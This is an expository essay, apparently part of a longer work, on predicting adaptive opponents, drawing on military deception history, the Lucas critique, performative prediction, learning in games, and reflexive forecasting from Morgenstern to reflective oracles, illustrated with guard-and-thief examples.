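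Surprise also seemed to help attackers. After Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of cases, attackers who achieved surprise inflicted 5.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.1 for those who did not. Among attackers who achieved surprise, the ratio was 6.3 with deception and 2.0 without it.

These figures probably overstate the case for deception. Whaley tried to include every strategic surprise or deception, but he hand-picked the battles that involved neither, and he warned that his cases were not statistical samples. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explained that he looked closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, and that even faint hints justified searching for more. He did not search battles without surprise as closely. He also treated lopsided casualties as a clue that surprise or deception had occurred, which makes the comparison of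 casualties partly circular. Failed deceptions may be missing too, since a ruse the enemy never noticed leaves little trace in the histories.

Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, took a random sample of 40 battles instead and found that 30 to 53% of military operations used deception, against earlier estimates of more than 80%. Whaley's 82% is the share of surprises, not of all operations, that involved deception, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Skeffington's result does suggest that deception is less common than a collection of famous surprises would imply.

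Whaley's most useful suggestion for defenders, which doesn't depend on these percentages, is to treat a detected deception as evidence about the enemy's real plan. Analysts who spot a dummy tank usually remove it from their maps and count only the real ones. He proposed mapping the dummies too, because their pattern shows what the enemy wants the analysts to believe.

### The attack on Israel in 1973

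On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli intelligence had failed to give adequate warning even though, according to Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* (2017), it had enough indicators to do so. Egypt could not hide the forces it was massing along the Suez Canal, close to the Israeli positions on the other bank, so it presented the build-up as an exercise like others it had held before.

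Israeli analysts tended to accept this because of assumptions they called "the concept". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. But President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the canal and hold ground on the far side under cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012) argue in *The Yom Kippur War* that Israeli and American leaders had ruled out total war and so failed to foresee a limited one.

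Sadat had also threatened war repeatedly. He called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not attack, then made more threats in 1972. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence regarded him as crying wolf by 1973. Whaley had found the same pattern in earlier wars. False alerts came before 17 of 102 surprise attacks but only 3 of 61 attacks that surprised nobody. In at least five of those 17 cases, some of the earlier warnings had been genuine, but the attacker had postponed the attack.

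Exercises can make even a large and expensive build-up uninformative. Suppose that Egyptian build-ups are 20 times as likely to be exercises as preparations for war, and look the same either way. A defender who sees one should then put the chance of war at 1 in 21, or just under 5%, however sharp the photographs are. Calling up the reserves would still be worthwhile if, in the event of war, it would prevent losses more than 21 times its cost. But the enemy can raise that threshold by holding more exercises, and a defender who responds to each of them has to pay for a call-up every time.

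A reliable agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ended this ambiguity early on 6 October by reporting that war would begin late that afternoon. According to the Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the agent gave no exact time, but the Israelis came to expect the attack at 6 p.m., four hours after it actually began.

Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, credits a masterfully executed plan. Brookings blames the failure largely on the concept. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces that explanation to Israel's official inquiry and questions it, pointing out that nobody can plan without working assumptions. The two causes are hard to separate because the deception worked by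 supporting what the Israelis already believed. Gartzke's exception for biased leaders implies that outsiders should have done better if the error was peculiar to the Israelis. The United States also failed to foresee the attack, although its analysts relied partly on Israeli assessments.

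## An opponent who learns

A defender's records can go out of date even if they are accurate and free of deception, because the other side learns. The guard's 80% figure held only while he kept to his old routine. Economists had the same problem when they used records of prices and spending to advise governments.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to simulate the effects of different policies. The models contained numbers estimated from past data, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar of income. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these simulations gave no useful information about a new policy, even if the models forecast the next few months well. The estimated numbers reflect decisions that people made while expecting a certain policy. A new policy changes what people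 expect, which changes their decisions and therefore the numbers.

One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his version, suppliers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than people expected.

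Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and suppliers expect 2% inflation because it has averaged that for years. Output is then 1% above its trend in years when inflation reaches 4%, and an economist who plots the records will find a reliable trade-off. If inflation rises permanently to 6%, output will return to its trend once suppliers expect the new rate. An economist who extrapolated from the records would wrongly predict that output would stay 2% above trend.

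The strength of the trade-off also depends on policy. If general prices and relative prices vary equally, suppliers in Lucas's model attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own market. If the government triples the variance of general prices, they attribute only a quarter, and the trade-off is half as strong. Lucas found a similar effect for tax credits on investment, since firms hurry to use a credit they expect to end. By his rough calculation, a credit that is typically in force one year in every six has about 4.5 times the effect of one that firms expect to be permanent.

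Lucas's remedy was to model how people's decisions depend on the policy they face, which means modelling their aims, constraints and expectations. He thought this could work when policy follows a settled rule that people understand. If a government changes course without explanation, people work out the change only gradually, and nobody can forecast their response. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A central bank can explain its policy to the public, but a guard who explained his plans to a thief would often help the thief.

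Aims and constraints also have to be estimated, and they can change. Lucas expected people's willingness to shift work from one period to another to be fairly stable, which is plausible for a whole economy, but a single thief may find a new buyer for stolen goods or a partner with a van. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites a demonstration by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy is itself open to the Lucas critique. Keynesian economists also questioned whether the critique explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. The critique establishes that regularities can shift when policy changes, but the size of the shift has to be measured in each case.

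### Forecasts that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem for machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this framework, the data depend on which predictive model is in use.

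A model can therefore be good in two senses. It is stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

Suppose a security firm forecasts each month what share of burglaries will hit site A, and spends that share of its patrol hours there. If it forecasts 60%, the true share is 60%. If it forecasts more, burglars move away from A, and if it forecasts less, they move towards it. Each month the firm retrains by using last month's true share as its new forecast. The table shows the forecasts, in percent, when the firm starts at 64% and burglars respond with different strengths.

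| Fall in the true share for each extra point of forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 64 | 58 | 61 | 59.5 | 60.25 |
| One point | 64 | 56 | 64 | 56 | 64 |
| One and a half points | 64 | 54 | 69 | 46.5 | 80.25 |

Retraining settles only in the first row, where the burglars' response is weaker than the change that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let ε be the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let γ measure how steeply the error curves upward around the best fit, and let β limit how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the burglary example, β and γ are equal, so ε must be less than one.

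They also showed that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A thief who always goes to the site that the guard thinks is less likely behaves this way.

The stable forecast in the first row is 60%, but the optimal one is 57.5%. Under the optimal forecast, 61.25% of burglaries hit A, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but burglaries are easier to predict because they are a little more concentrated on one site. The average squared error per burglary is 0.239, compared with 0.240 for the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under conditions like those above, stable and optimal models are always close together when the data respond weakly to the model.

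However, neither forecast gives the best defence. With the guard's losses of 100 at A and 60 at B, spending 60% of patrol hours at A leads to an average loss of 38.4 per attempt, even though the forecast behind that split is exactly right. Spending 84% there would reduce the loss to 33.9.

The theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. That holds for an opponent who reacts by a fixed rule, but an opponent who learns may change the rule. If the burglars became better at reading the patrols and their behavior shifted from the first row of the table to the third, a forecast that had settled would start to swing after the first small error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrated their results with real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond to the bank's model, so their example doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

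Several papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that retraining can tolerate a stronger response if only part of the data responds to the model. If the forecast did not affect half of the burglaries in the third row, the effective response would be 0.75 and the forecasts would settle. *Performative Learning Theory* lets next month's data depend on this month's data as well as on the model, so it covers burglars who change their habits slowly. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* deals with small samples by discarding the early rounds of retraining and averaging the later ones, but the response must still be weak enough. A survey from the same year, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, confirms that simple retraining is not guaranteed to settle unless the original conditions hold.

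*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the most general result. It shows that any method of updating converges to stability, however the data respond, if its average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. But stability can be of little use against an opponent. Where the thief always picks the site that the guard thinks less likely, no single model is stable, so stability has to mean a mixture of models. A forecaster who adjusts a little each night will end up hovering around 50%, which is stable but doesn't help the guard choose a site.

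### When both sides learn

In performative prediction only the forecaster retrains, but *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies rock-paper-scissors between two players who both learn. Each player uses a move more often if it has done better than that player's average, and less often if it has done worse. The changes are gradual, so equations like those of physics describe them exactly.

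In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie is worth nothing, the two players' habits circle without ever approaching the equilibrium, which is to choose each move a third of the time. This circling is regular, so it could be predicted. Chaos appears when one player gains something from a tie and the other loses the same amount. Of the five starting points for which Sato and colleagues give figures, three led to chaos when a tie was worth a quarter of a win, and four when it was worth half. In the most chaotic case, a small difference in the starting habits doubles about every 11 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

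Someone who knew both players' learning rules and starting habits could forecast their play for a while, as meteorologists forecast the weather, so chaos alone doesn't make the players harder to simulate than the weather. But real players have a reason to change their rules. As Sato and colleagues point out, if one player learns in a regular way, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit that regularity. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because the other side could exploit anything more predictable. They did not prove this, and the players in their model cannot extrapolate. On average, those players do exactly as well as they would at equilibrium, although their results vary more.

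Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such behaviour is typical of larger games. They generated random games with 50 possible moves per player and used a learning rule that experimental economists had fitted to real people. Some games settled down, while others went into repeating cycles or chaos. In the most complicated cases, a player would hardly use a move for a long time and then suddenly use it often.

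Their results are somewhat encouraging for someone facing a pure enemy, because learning usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot old results quickly. It usually failed to settle when the two sides' payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories. The players in the rock-paper-scissors study never forgot anything, which helps explain why their learning did not settle even in a zero-sum game.

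Galla and Farmer also conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method, since predicting high-dimensional chaos would take an impractical amount of past data. Their simulations don't establish this because they used only one family of learning rules. Experiments have found values for people's memory and decisiveness that are near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used small games. Later, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that complex behaviour becomes the norm as the number of players grows, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two players and two moves each. The 2017 paper leaves open whether real people learn in this way and whether experiments could detect the chaos.

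### Limits on rational learners

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players will learn to predict each other if each starts out giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that this condition is hard to meet. In many games, if players start with suitably open-minded beliefs and then choose their best strategies, each will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

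This example adapts one from a 1996 draft by Nachbar to the guard and the thief. Sites A and B hold goods of equal value, and each night both men choose a site at the same time. Each thinks the other follows one of three strategies: always A, always B, or a coin toss every night. From the second night on, the guard's best plan is to go to the site the thief chose on the first night, and the thief's is to avoid the site the guard chose that night. Neither plan is among the three strategies the other man considered.

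Suppose that on the first night the guard goes to A and the thief to B. Every night after that, both go to B. The thief has seen the guard at both places, so he rules out "always A" and "always B" and concludes that the guard is tossing a coin. B would then be as good a choice as A, so he keeps going there and attributes getting caught to bad luck.

A real thief would soon think of a fourth possibility. But if both men add more complicated strategies to their lists, the best replies become more complicated too and fall outside the lists again. Nachbar proved that this happens for any set of strategies that meets certain conditions of even-handedness, such as treating the two players alike and not leaving out trivial variations. In games like the guard's, it happens no matter how much the players care about the future. As he pointed out, the result shows only that open-mindedness and good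 reasoning don't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail or even that it probably will.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, narrowed the result by arguing that players need to be able to predict only the behaviour that sensible opponents would choose, not every behaviour on the list. With that change, rational players can learn to predict each other in many games where they gain by coordinating, such as two drivers choosing which side of the road to use. The difficulty remains in games like the guard's, where one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match.

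Foster and Young (2001) give a stronger result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. It covers any initial beliefs and any learning rule, provided that the players learn only from each other's actions. The crucial assumption is that neither player knows the other's exact payoffs.

Suppose the thief thinks there is a 60% chance that the guard will be at A tonight. He then expects a raid to succeed 40% of the time at A and 60% of the time at B. A perfectly rational thief will toss a coin only if the two raids are worth exactly the same to him, which requires the goods at A to be worth exactly 1.5 times those at B. If his valuations could be any numbers within some range, the probability of an exact match is zero, so he will pick one site rather than toss a coin. By the same reasoning, the guard will too. If both men predicted well, the guard would go to the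 thief's site and the thief would go to the site without the guard, but these can't both happen. So on almost every night, at least one of them is badly wrong about what the other will do.

That argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. They studied zero-sum games where every equilibrium involves randomising over all the moves and each player's payoffs include a small element hidden from the other. They proved that in these games at least one player will never learn to predict the other.

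The proof depends on perfect rationality, since a thief who ignored tiny differences in value could still toss a coin. It also applies only to the players, not to observers. Foster and Young note that long-run averages may be quite regular, so an observer might correctly predict that half of all raids will hit A without being able to say where tonight's raid will be. Climate records are similarly useful when a weather forecast no longer has any skill. But a defender who acts on a simulation is one of the players, and the thief can respond to the defender's actions.

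### How predictable people are

Real people are not perfectly rational, and this makes them easier to predict. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people playing 2,416 two-player games in which each player had two options. They trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each option, then scored other theories on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%.

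The assumption that people play the equilibrium scored only 24%. A simple model scored 82% by assuming that people think only one step ahead, make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and dislike risk. When the researchers let people's error rates and their beliefs about others' errors vary from game to game, the score rose to 96%. People made more mistakes in games that were harder to work out, and a follow-up experiment with 500 new games supported this explanation.

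This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that strategic behaviour is inherently unpredictable, but it has limits. The network's score of 100% is a benchmark rather than perfect accuracy, and it concerns the choices of groups, not individuals. The researchers used only games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes games like the guard's. Most importantly, the players got no feedback between games and changed partners each time, so they could not learn about an opponent.

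The same kind of model shows how much learning could matter. Suppose the goods are again worth 100 at A and 60 at B, and new thieves assume that the guard is equally likely to be at either. They expect to gain 50 from raiding A and 30 from raiding B. With a moderate error rate (0.05 in the model's formula), 73% of them will choose A. A guard who knows this can stand at A and lose only 16 per raid on average.

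Once the thieves have noticed that the guard is at A about 80% of the time, a raid on A is worth only 20 to them and a raid on B is worth 48. The same formula now predicts that 80% of them will raid B, and if the guard is still at A, his expected loss is 48. The model predicts the switch correctly if its user knows what the thieves have noticed, which the user could not have learned from a record of their earlier choices.

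The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues have used models of this kind outside the laboratory to plan security patrols and forecast where poachers will set snares. Poaching records have the same weakness as the guard's records, because rangers find snares only where they patrol, and poachers may move in response.

Researchers can also fit models of how people learn. One of these, the rule that Galla and Farmer used, describes people in experiments reasonably well, but its settings differ a great deal from one game to another. One setting measures how much people learn from the options they did not choose, compared with those they did. Its fitted values range from 0, where people ignore the unchosen options, to 0.94, where they give them almost equal weight. An analyst who measured how people learn in one conflict could therefore be badly wrong about how they will learn in the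 next.

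## An opponent who anticipates the simulation

A thief who has never met the guard can still work out what the guard's advisers will probably recommend. Site A holds more valuable goods than site B, so he expects them to send the guard to A, and he goes to B. He changes his plan because he expects the advisers to predict it, not because he has learned from earlier nights.

Reflexivity is the effect of a prediction or simulation on the behaviour it describes. The burglars reacted slowly to each month's patrols because they needed time to notice where the patrols went. An opponent who anticipates a simulation can react before anyone acts on its results. Reflexivity can therefore arise the first time two sides meet, and it may not show up in records of past encounters.

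Reflexivity also occurs without an enemy. Elkus (2013), in *Hot Models, Hard Questions*, relays a claim by finance scholars and sociologists that financial theory has been an "engine" as well as a "camera", because people built market practices around the models meant to explain them.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of the problem in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, his 1928 work on economic forecasting, and returned to it in 1935. His example came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is taking a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and his enemy Professor Moriarty is following him. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. Moriarty will kill Holmes if both men get out at the same station; otherwise Holmes escapes.

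Moriarty will go to Dover if he expects Holmes to go there. Holmes can foresee this, so he should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee that too and stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Whichever stations they choose, one of them has a reason to switch.

The regress needs four premises. Holmes wants them to choose different stations, while Moriarty wants them to choose the same one. Each has to choose without seeing the other's choice. Each can reproduce the other's reasoning in full. Reasoning leads each man to one definite station. Suppose it leads Holmes to Dover. Moriarty reproduces that reasoning and goes to Dover too, but Holmes can reproduce Moriarty's reasoning, so he sees that Dover is the wrong choice. The same happens with Canterbury, so the four premises can't all be true.

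Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction. Two friends trying to meet could settle on either station. If one man could see the other's move before choosing, he would win. In the story, Holmes thinks one step further than Moriarty, gets out at Canterbury and watches the pursuing train go past. The remaining way to avoid the contradiction is to choose a station at random, which is covered in the next section.

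People often stop reasoning early. In the experiments with thousands of players described in the previous section, a model that assumes people think only one step ahead predicted their choices fairly well. Someone who knew where an opponent stopped could reason one step further and win. But the right answer flips with every step, so if Moriarty overestimates or underestimates Holmes's reasoning by one step, he ends up at the wrong station.

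### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Publishing a forecast can make it false (self-defeating) or true (self-fulfilling). A widely believed forecast that a sound bank will fail can be self-fulfilling, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Morgenstern's regress led people to believe that nobody could reliably publish a correct forecast about society. If a forecaster corrected a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people would react to the corrected forecast, and so on.

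Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose the turnout in a local election is 0.30 plus half the turnout that people expect. With no forecast they expect 0.40, so turnout will be 0.50. A pollster who predicts 0.50 will be right if she keeps the forecast private, but if she publishes it and everyone believes her, turnout will be 0.55. The only forecast that stays correct when people believe it is the *F* that satisfies *F* = 0.30 + 0.5*F*, which is 0.60. If she publishes 0.60, turnout will be 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60.

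Such a figure must exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes. If the pollster forecasts a turnout of 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if she forecasts 1, it can't be higher. Because the result doesn't jump as she raises the forecast from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year. Both proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many quantities at once.

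The forecaster doesn't have to find the right figure by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), correcting the philosopher Roger Buck, who thought their theorem depended on a series of adjusted forecasts closing in on the right one. When the burglars moved one and a half points for every point of forecast, monthly retraining sent the security firm's forecasts swinging further and further from 60%. But if the firm had known how the burglars would respond, it could have forecast 60% in the first month and been right.

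That knowledge is hard to get, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters believe the pollster and the others still expect 0.40, a forecast of 0.60 leads to a turnout of 0.55, and the correct forecast would have been about 0.53.

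Correct public forecasts are easier to make in Palacio-Vera's own model, which divides a large crowd into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits. When the crowd contains enough hermits and people revise their expectations after each mistake, a forecaster who could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, without knowing how many people will believe it. A thief avoiding a guard behaves like a hermit, but this result depends on a crowd in which no single person affects the outcome.

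Correct public forecasts are harder to obtain for markets under uncertainty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, required only that a public forecast be statistically correct. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, such a forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When no published forecast can be right

Elkus describes the El Farol problem, in which people want to visit a small bar in Santa Fe only if it isn't too crowded. In a simplified version, 100 people read the same attendance forecast, and each goes only if it is below 60. Any published forecast will be wrong, because all 100 people go if it is 59 or less and nobody goes if it is 60 or more.

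Attendance stays between 0 and 100, so continuity is the condition that fails. Because everyone has the same limit, attendance drops from 100 to 0 as the forecast passes 60, skipping the value that would have matched the forecast. If people's limits were spread evenly between 0 and 100, attendance would be roughly 100 minus the forecast, and a forecast of 50 would come true. A count of people always changes in steps, but in a large crowd the steps are too small to matter.

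The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against Simon that elections can have a similar jump. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers voters who turn against a candidate as soon as a forecast shows him winning. Suppose he would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but 10% of the electorate would switch to his rival if he seemed sure to win. A forecast that he will win would reduce his vote to 45%, and a forecast that he will lose would leave it at 55%, so both would be wrong. If only 3% would switch, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

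Scriven also noticed that Simon's pollster, unlike the voters, knows how the electorate would vote without a forecast and how it would respond to one. But a rich voter could pay for a matching poll, work out what she was going to publish and act to make it wrong. An enemy with an intelligence service is more like that rich voter than an ordinary electorate. A thief who always goes to the unguarded site also changes his response abruptly rather than gradually, like the crowd at El Farol.

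### Whether anyone is unpredictable in principle

A guard can try to avoid these difficulties by keeping his forecast secret. Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't help in some conflicts, because the predictor can't reach a correct prediction in the first place.

His proof assumes three things about the person making the choice, whom his critics call the avoider. The avoider chooses rationally and can take any of the options. He gains more from upsetting the prediction than he could lose by taking a less attractive option. He also knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies before he has to choose. Suppose the information implies that a thief will go to A. The thief works this out and goes to B, so some of the information must have been false. If all of it is true, then, it can't imply where he will go.

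Working out the answer and then reversing it doesn't help, because the thief can reproduce the reversal too. Scriven observed that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way, so the argument doesn't rely on anything peculiar to the human mind. He also accepted that the avoider's choice has causes and that someone might explain it fully afterwards.

The conditions still allow some correct predictions. A third person can predict the thief correctly using information he lacks. If there are only two sites and two predictors disagree, one of them must be right. A predictor can also succeed by using information that the thief wrongly believes he has accounted for.

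Scriven thought an avoider could also falsify statistical forecasts. If the forecast is that he will choose A on 70% of nights, he can choose it on 30%. But subtracting the forecast from 100% doesn't work when the forecast is 50%, because the result is the same. He could choose A on some other percentage of nights, but the guard could then exploit the pattern.

An avoider also gains from having more options. In one of Scriven's examples, the Soviet Union may attack either of two American cities, and the United States has enough anti-missile defences to protect only one, with a 75% chance of success. If the Americans have to guess which city, their overall chance of success is half that, or 37.5%. If the Soviet planners add three more cities to their list, that chance falls to 15%.

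*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) raised the main objection, that Scriven had tacitly assumed the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, his failure shows only that he needed a better computer, and if the avoider can't finish, he never finds out what to avoid. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

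Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need one hour more than the other has to finish their calculations. If the predictor has ten hours and the avoider eight, only the predictor finishes, and the prediction comes true. If the avoider has ten and the predictor eight, the predictor doesn't finish, so there is no prediction for the avoider to defeat. If both have ten, neither finishes. No pair of times lets both finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that real cases are different. For any predictor there may be an avoider who can defeat him, but it doesn't follow that a single avoider can defeat every predictor. Scriven could save his proof by giving the avoider unlimited time, but Lewis and Richardson replied that the avoider would then have to be capable of a calculation that never ends.

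The objection refutes the claim that some people are unpredictable in principle. It is less useful to a guard, because a thief can bribe the analyst or watch where the guard goes, and so learn the prediction without repeating the calculation.

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) studies "inference devices", which are any physical systems used to observe, predict or remember. Such a device is part of the universe it answers questions about, and this alone limits what it can infer, whatever the laws of physics are. Wolpert shows that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, roughly the counterpart of a computer that can run any program.

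Two machines can't both be right about everything, including each other. Suppose we ask one machine whether a second will answer yes, and ask the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. This is Holmes and Moriarty's problem without the motives. It doesn't rule out forecasts that are usually right. Wolpert's limits also apply to weather computers, since they are part of the universe too, but a storm doesn't depend on what the computer prints.

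### Reasoners who can model each other

Two programs that choose their moves by simulating each other may never finish. The guard's program runs the thief's, which runs the guard's, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain this problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and develop a way for such reasoners to hold consistent beliefs about each other.

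Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth" condition requires each player to give some probability to the strategy the other is using. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set. Nachbar's theorem shows why this is hard.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that contains the best reply to an opponent who uses one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems close and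 then defect first, which is a strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

Leike and colleagues built a much larger set using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether any given program will output 1 with a probability above some number. That given program may also use the oracle, so a program can even query the oracle about itself.

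Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 0, and the oracle is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. A reflective oracle avoids this apparent paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. If it answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the borderline case where any answer is allowed. No other frequency is consistent. Like the pollster's 0.60, the oracle's answer remains correct after the program has reacted to it.

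With such an oracle, the set of strategies includes both every strategy an ordinary computer can follow and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues show that rational players who hold such beliefs come close to equilibrium in a repeated game if they know its rules. They note that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In matching pennies, which is like the guard's game with two equally valuable sites, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time.

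When the players don't know the rules either, reasoning perfectly from their beliefs may not lead them to equilibrium. A player who fears that some move would do permanent damage may never try it, and so never find out that it was safe. Both papers instead use Thompson sampling, in which the player from time to time picks one theory of the world at random, with likelier theories picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the players experiment enough to approach equilibrium.

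These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems in the previous section because they drop some of the theorems' assumptions. One version of Nachbar's theorem assumes that every random strategy in the set has a non-random counterpart that makes only moves the random one makes reasonably often. Some strategies that use the oracle have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's proof requires small hidden payoffs that can take any value in a range, which Wyeth and colleagues do not allow. In their setting, the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two moves have exactly the same value, which lets a rational player choose between them at random.

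No computer can be a reflective oracle. A program can at best compute one "in the limit", by producing a series of answers that eventually settle on the right ones. Nobody can tell whether the current answer is close, so a general with a deadline would not know how far to trust it.

All the players also have to use the same oracle. When several sets of beliefs would be consistent, the oracle picks one, and every player relies on that choice. Opponents have no obvious reason to share an oracle or to trust it.

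### Spying on simulations

Armed forces try out their plans in wargames, simulated conflicts in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape what happens. The plans and weapons in a rival's wargames are obvious targets for spies, as is the way the rival plays, which may reveal how commanders think and what risks they will take. In 1927, 17 German officers, none ranked above lieutenant colonel or the naval equivalent, took part in a game at the defence ministry in Berlin. They ended the Second World War as ten field marshals, six full generals and a grand admiral. The German army used such games to judge its officers' characters, and a foreign observer could have done the same.

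The results of a game are a less reliable guide to what an opponent will do, because leaders may ignore them. In the summer of 1941, students at Japan's Total War Research Institute spent 40 days simulating a war with the Allies and concluded that Japan could not win a long one. They presented their findings to the prime minister and cabinet in late August. The army minister, who became prime minister two months later, forbade them to make the report public, and Japan went to war in December. A spy who had stolen only the report might have expected Japan to stay at peace, whereas the army minister's reaction was better evidence of what Japan would do.

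The guard can estimate the value of secrecy. With his original figures, his expected loss from standing at A is 12 per attack if the thief keeps to his old habits, and 60 if the thief learns the plan and goes to B. A 25% chance of a leak therefore doubles the expected loss, to 24. A defender can also deceive the enemy by leaking a wargame of a plan he doesn't intend to carry out. An enemy who suspects this can check whether senior officers are taking the game more seriously than usual.

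Acting on a good prediction can also alert the opponent to it. Scriven advised a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until it could bring a very large gain. Suppose the guard has an informant who can help him prevent three losses of 10 and then one of 100. Each time he uses the information, there is an even chance that the thief will notice and silence the informant. The guard will save 30 on average if he uses the information from the start, and 100 if he waits for the large raid. This assumes that he knows the large raid is coming and can bear the smaller losses until then.

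Publishing a simulation makes sense when the aim is to deter. Suppose a successful raid is worth 60 to the thief and getting caught costs him 90. He will raid if he thinks the chance of capture is below 40%. If he believes it is 30% and the guard's simulation gives 50%, the guard can prevent the raid by convincing him of the higher figure. This requires proof, because the thief will discount a bare claim. Once guards with strong defences can provide that proof, a thief who knows that the guard has run a simulation, but hears nothing about the result, can infer that the chance of capture is probably below 40%.

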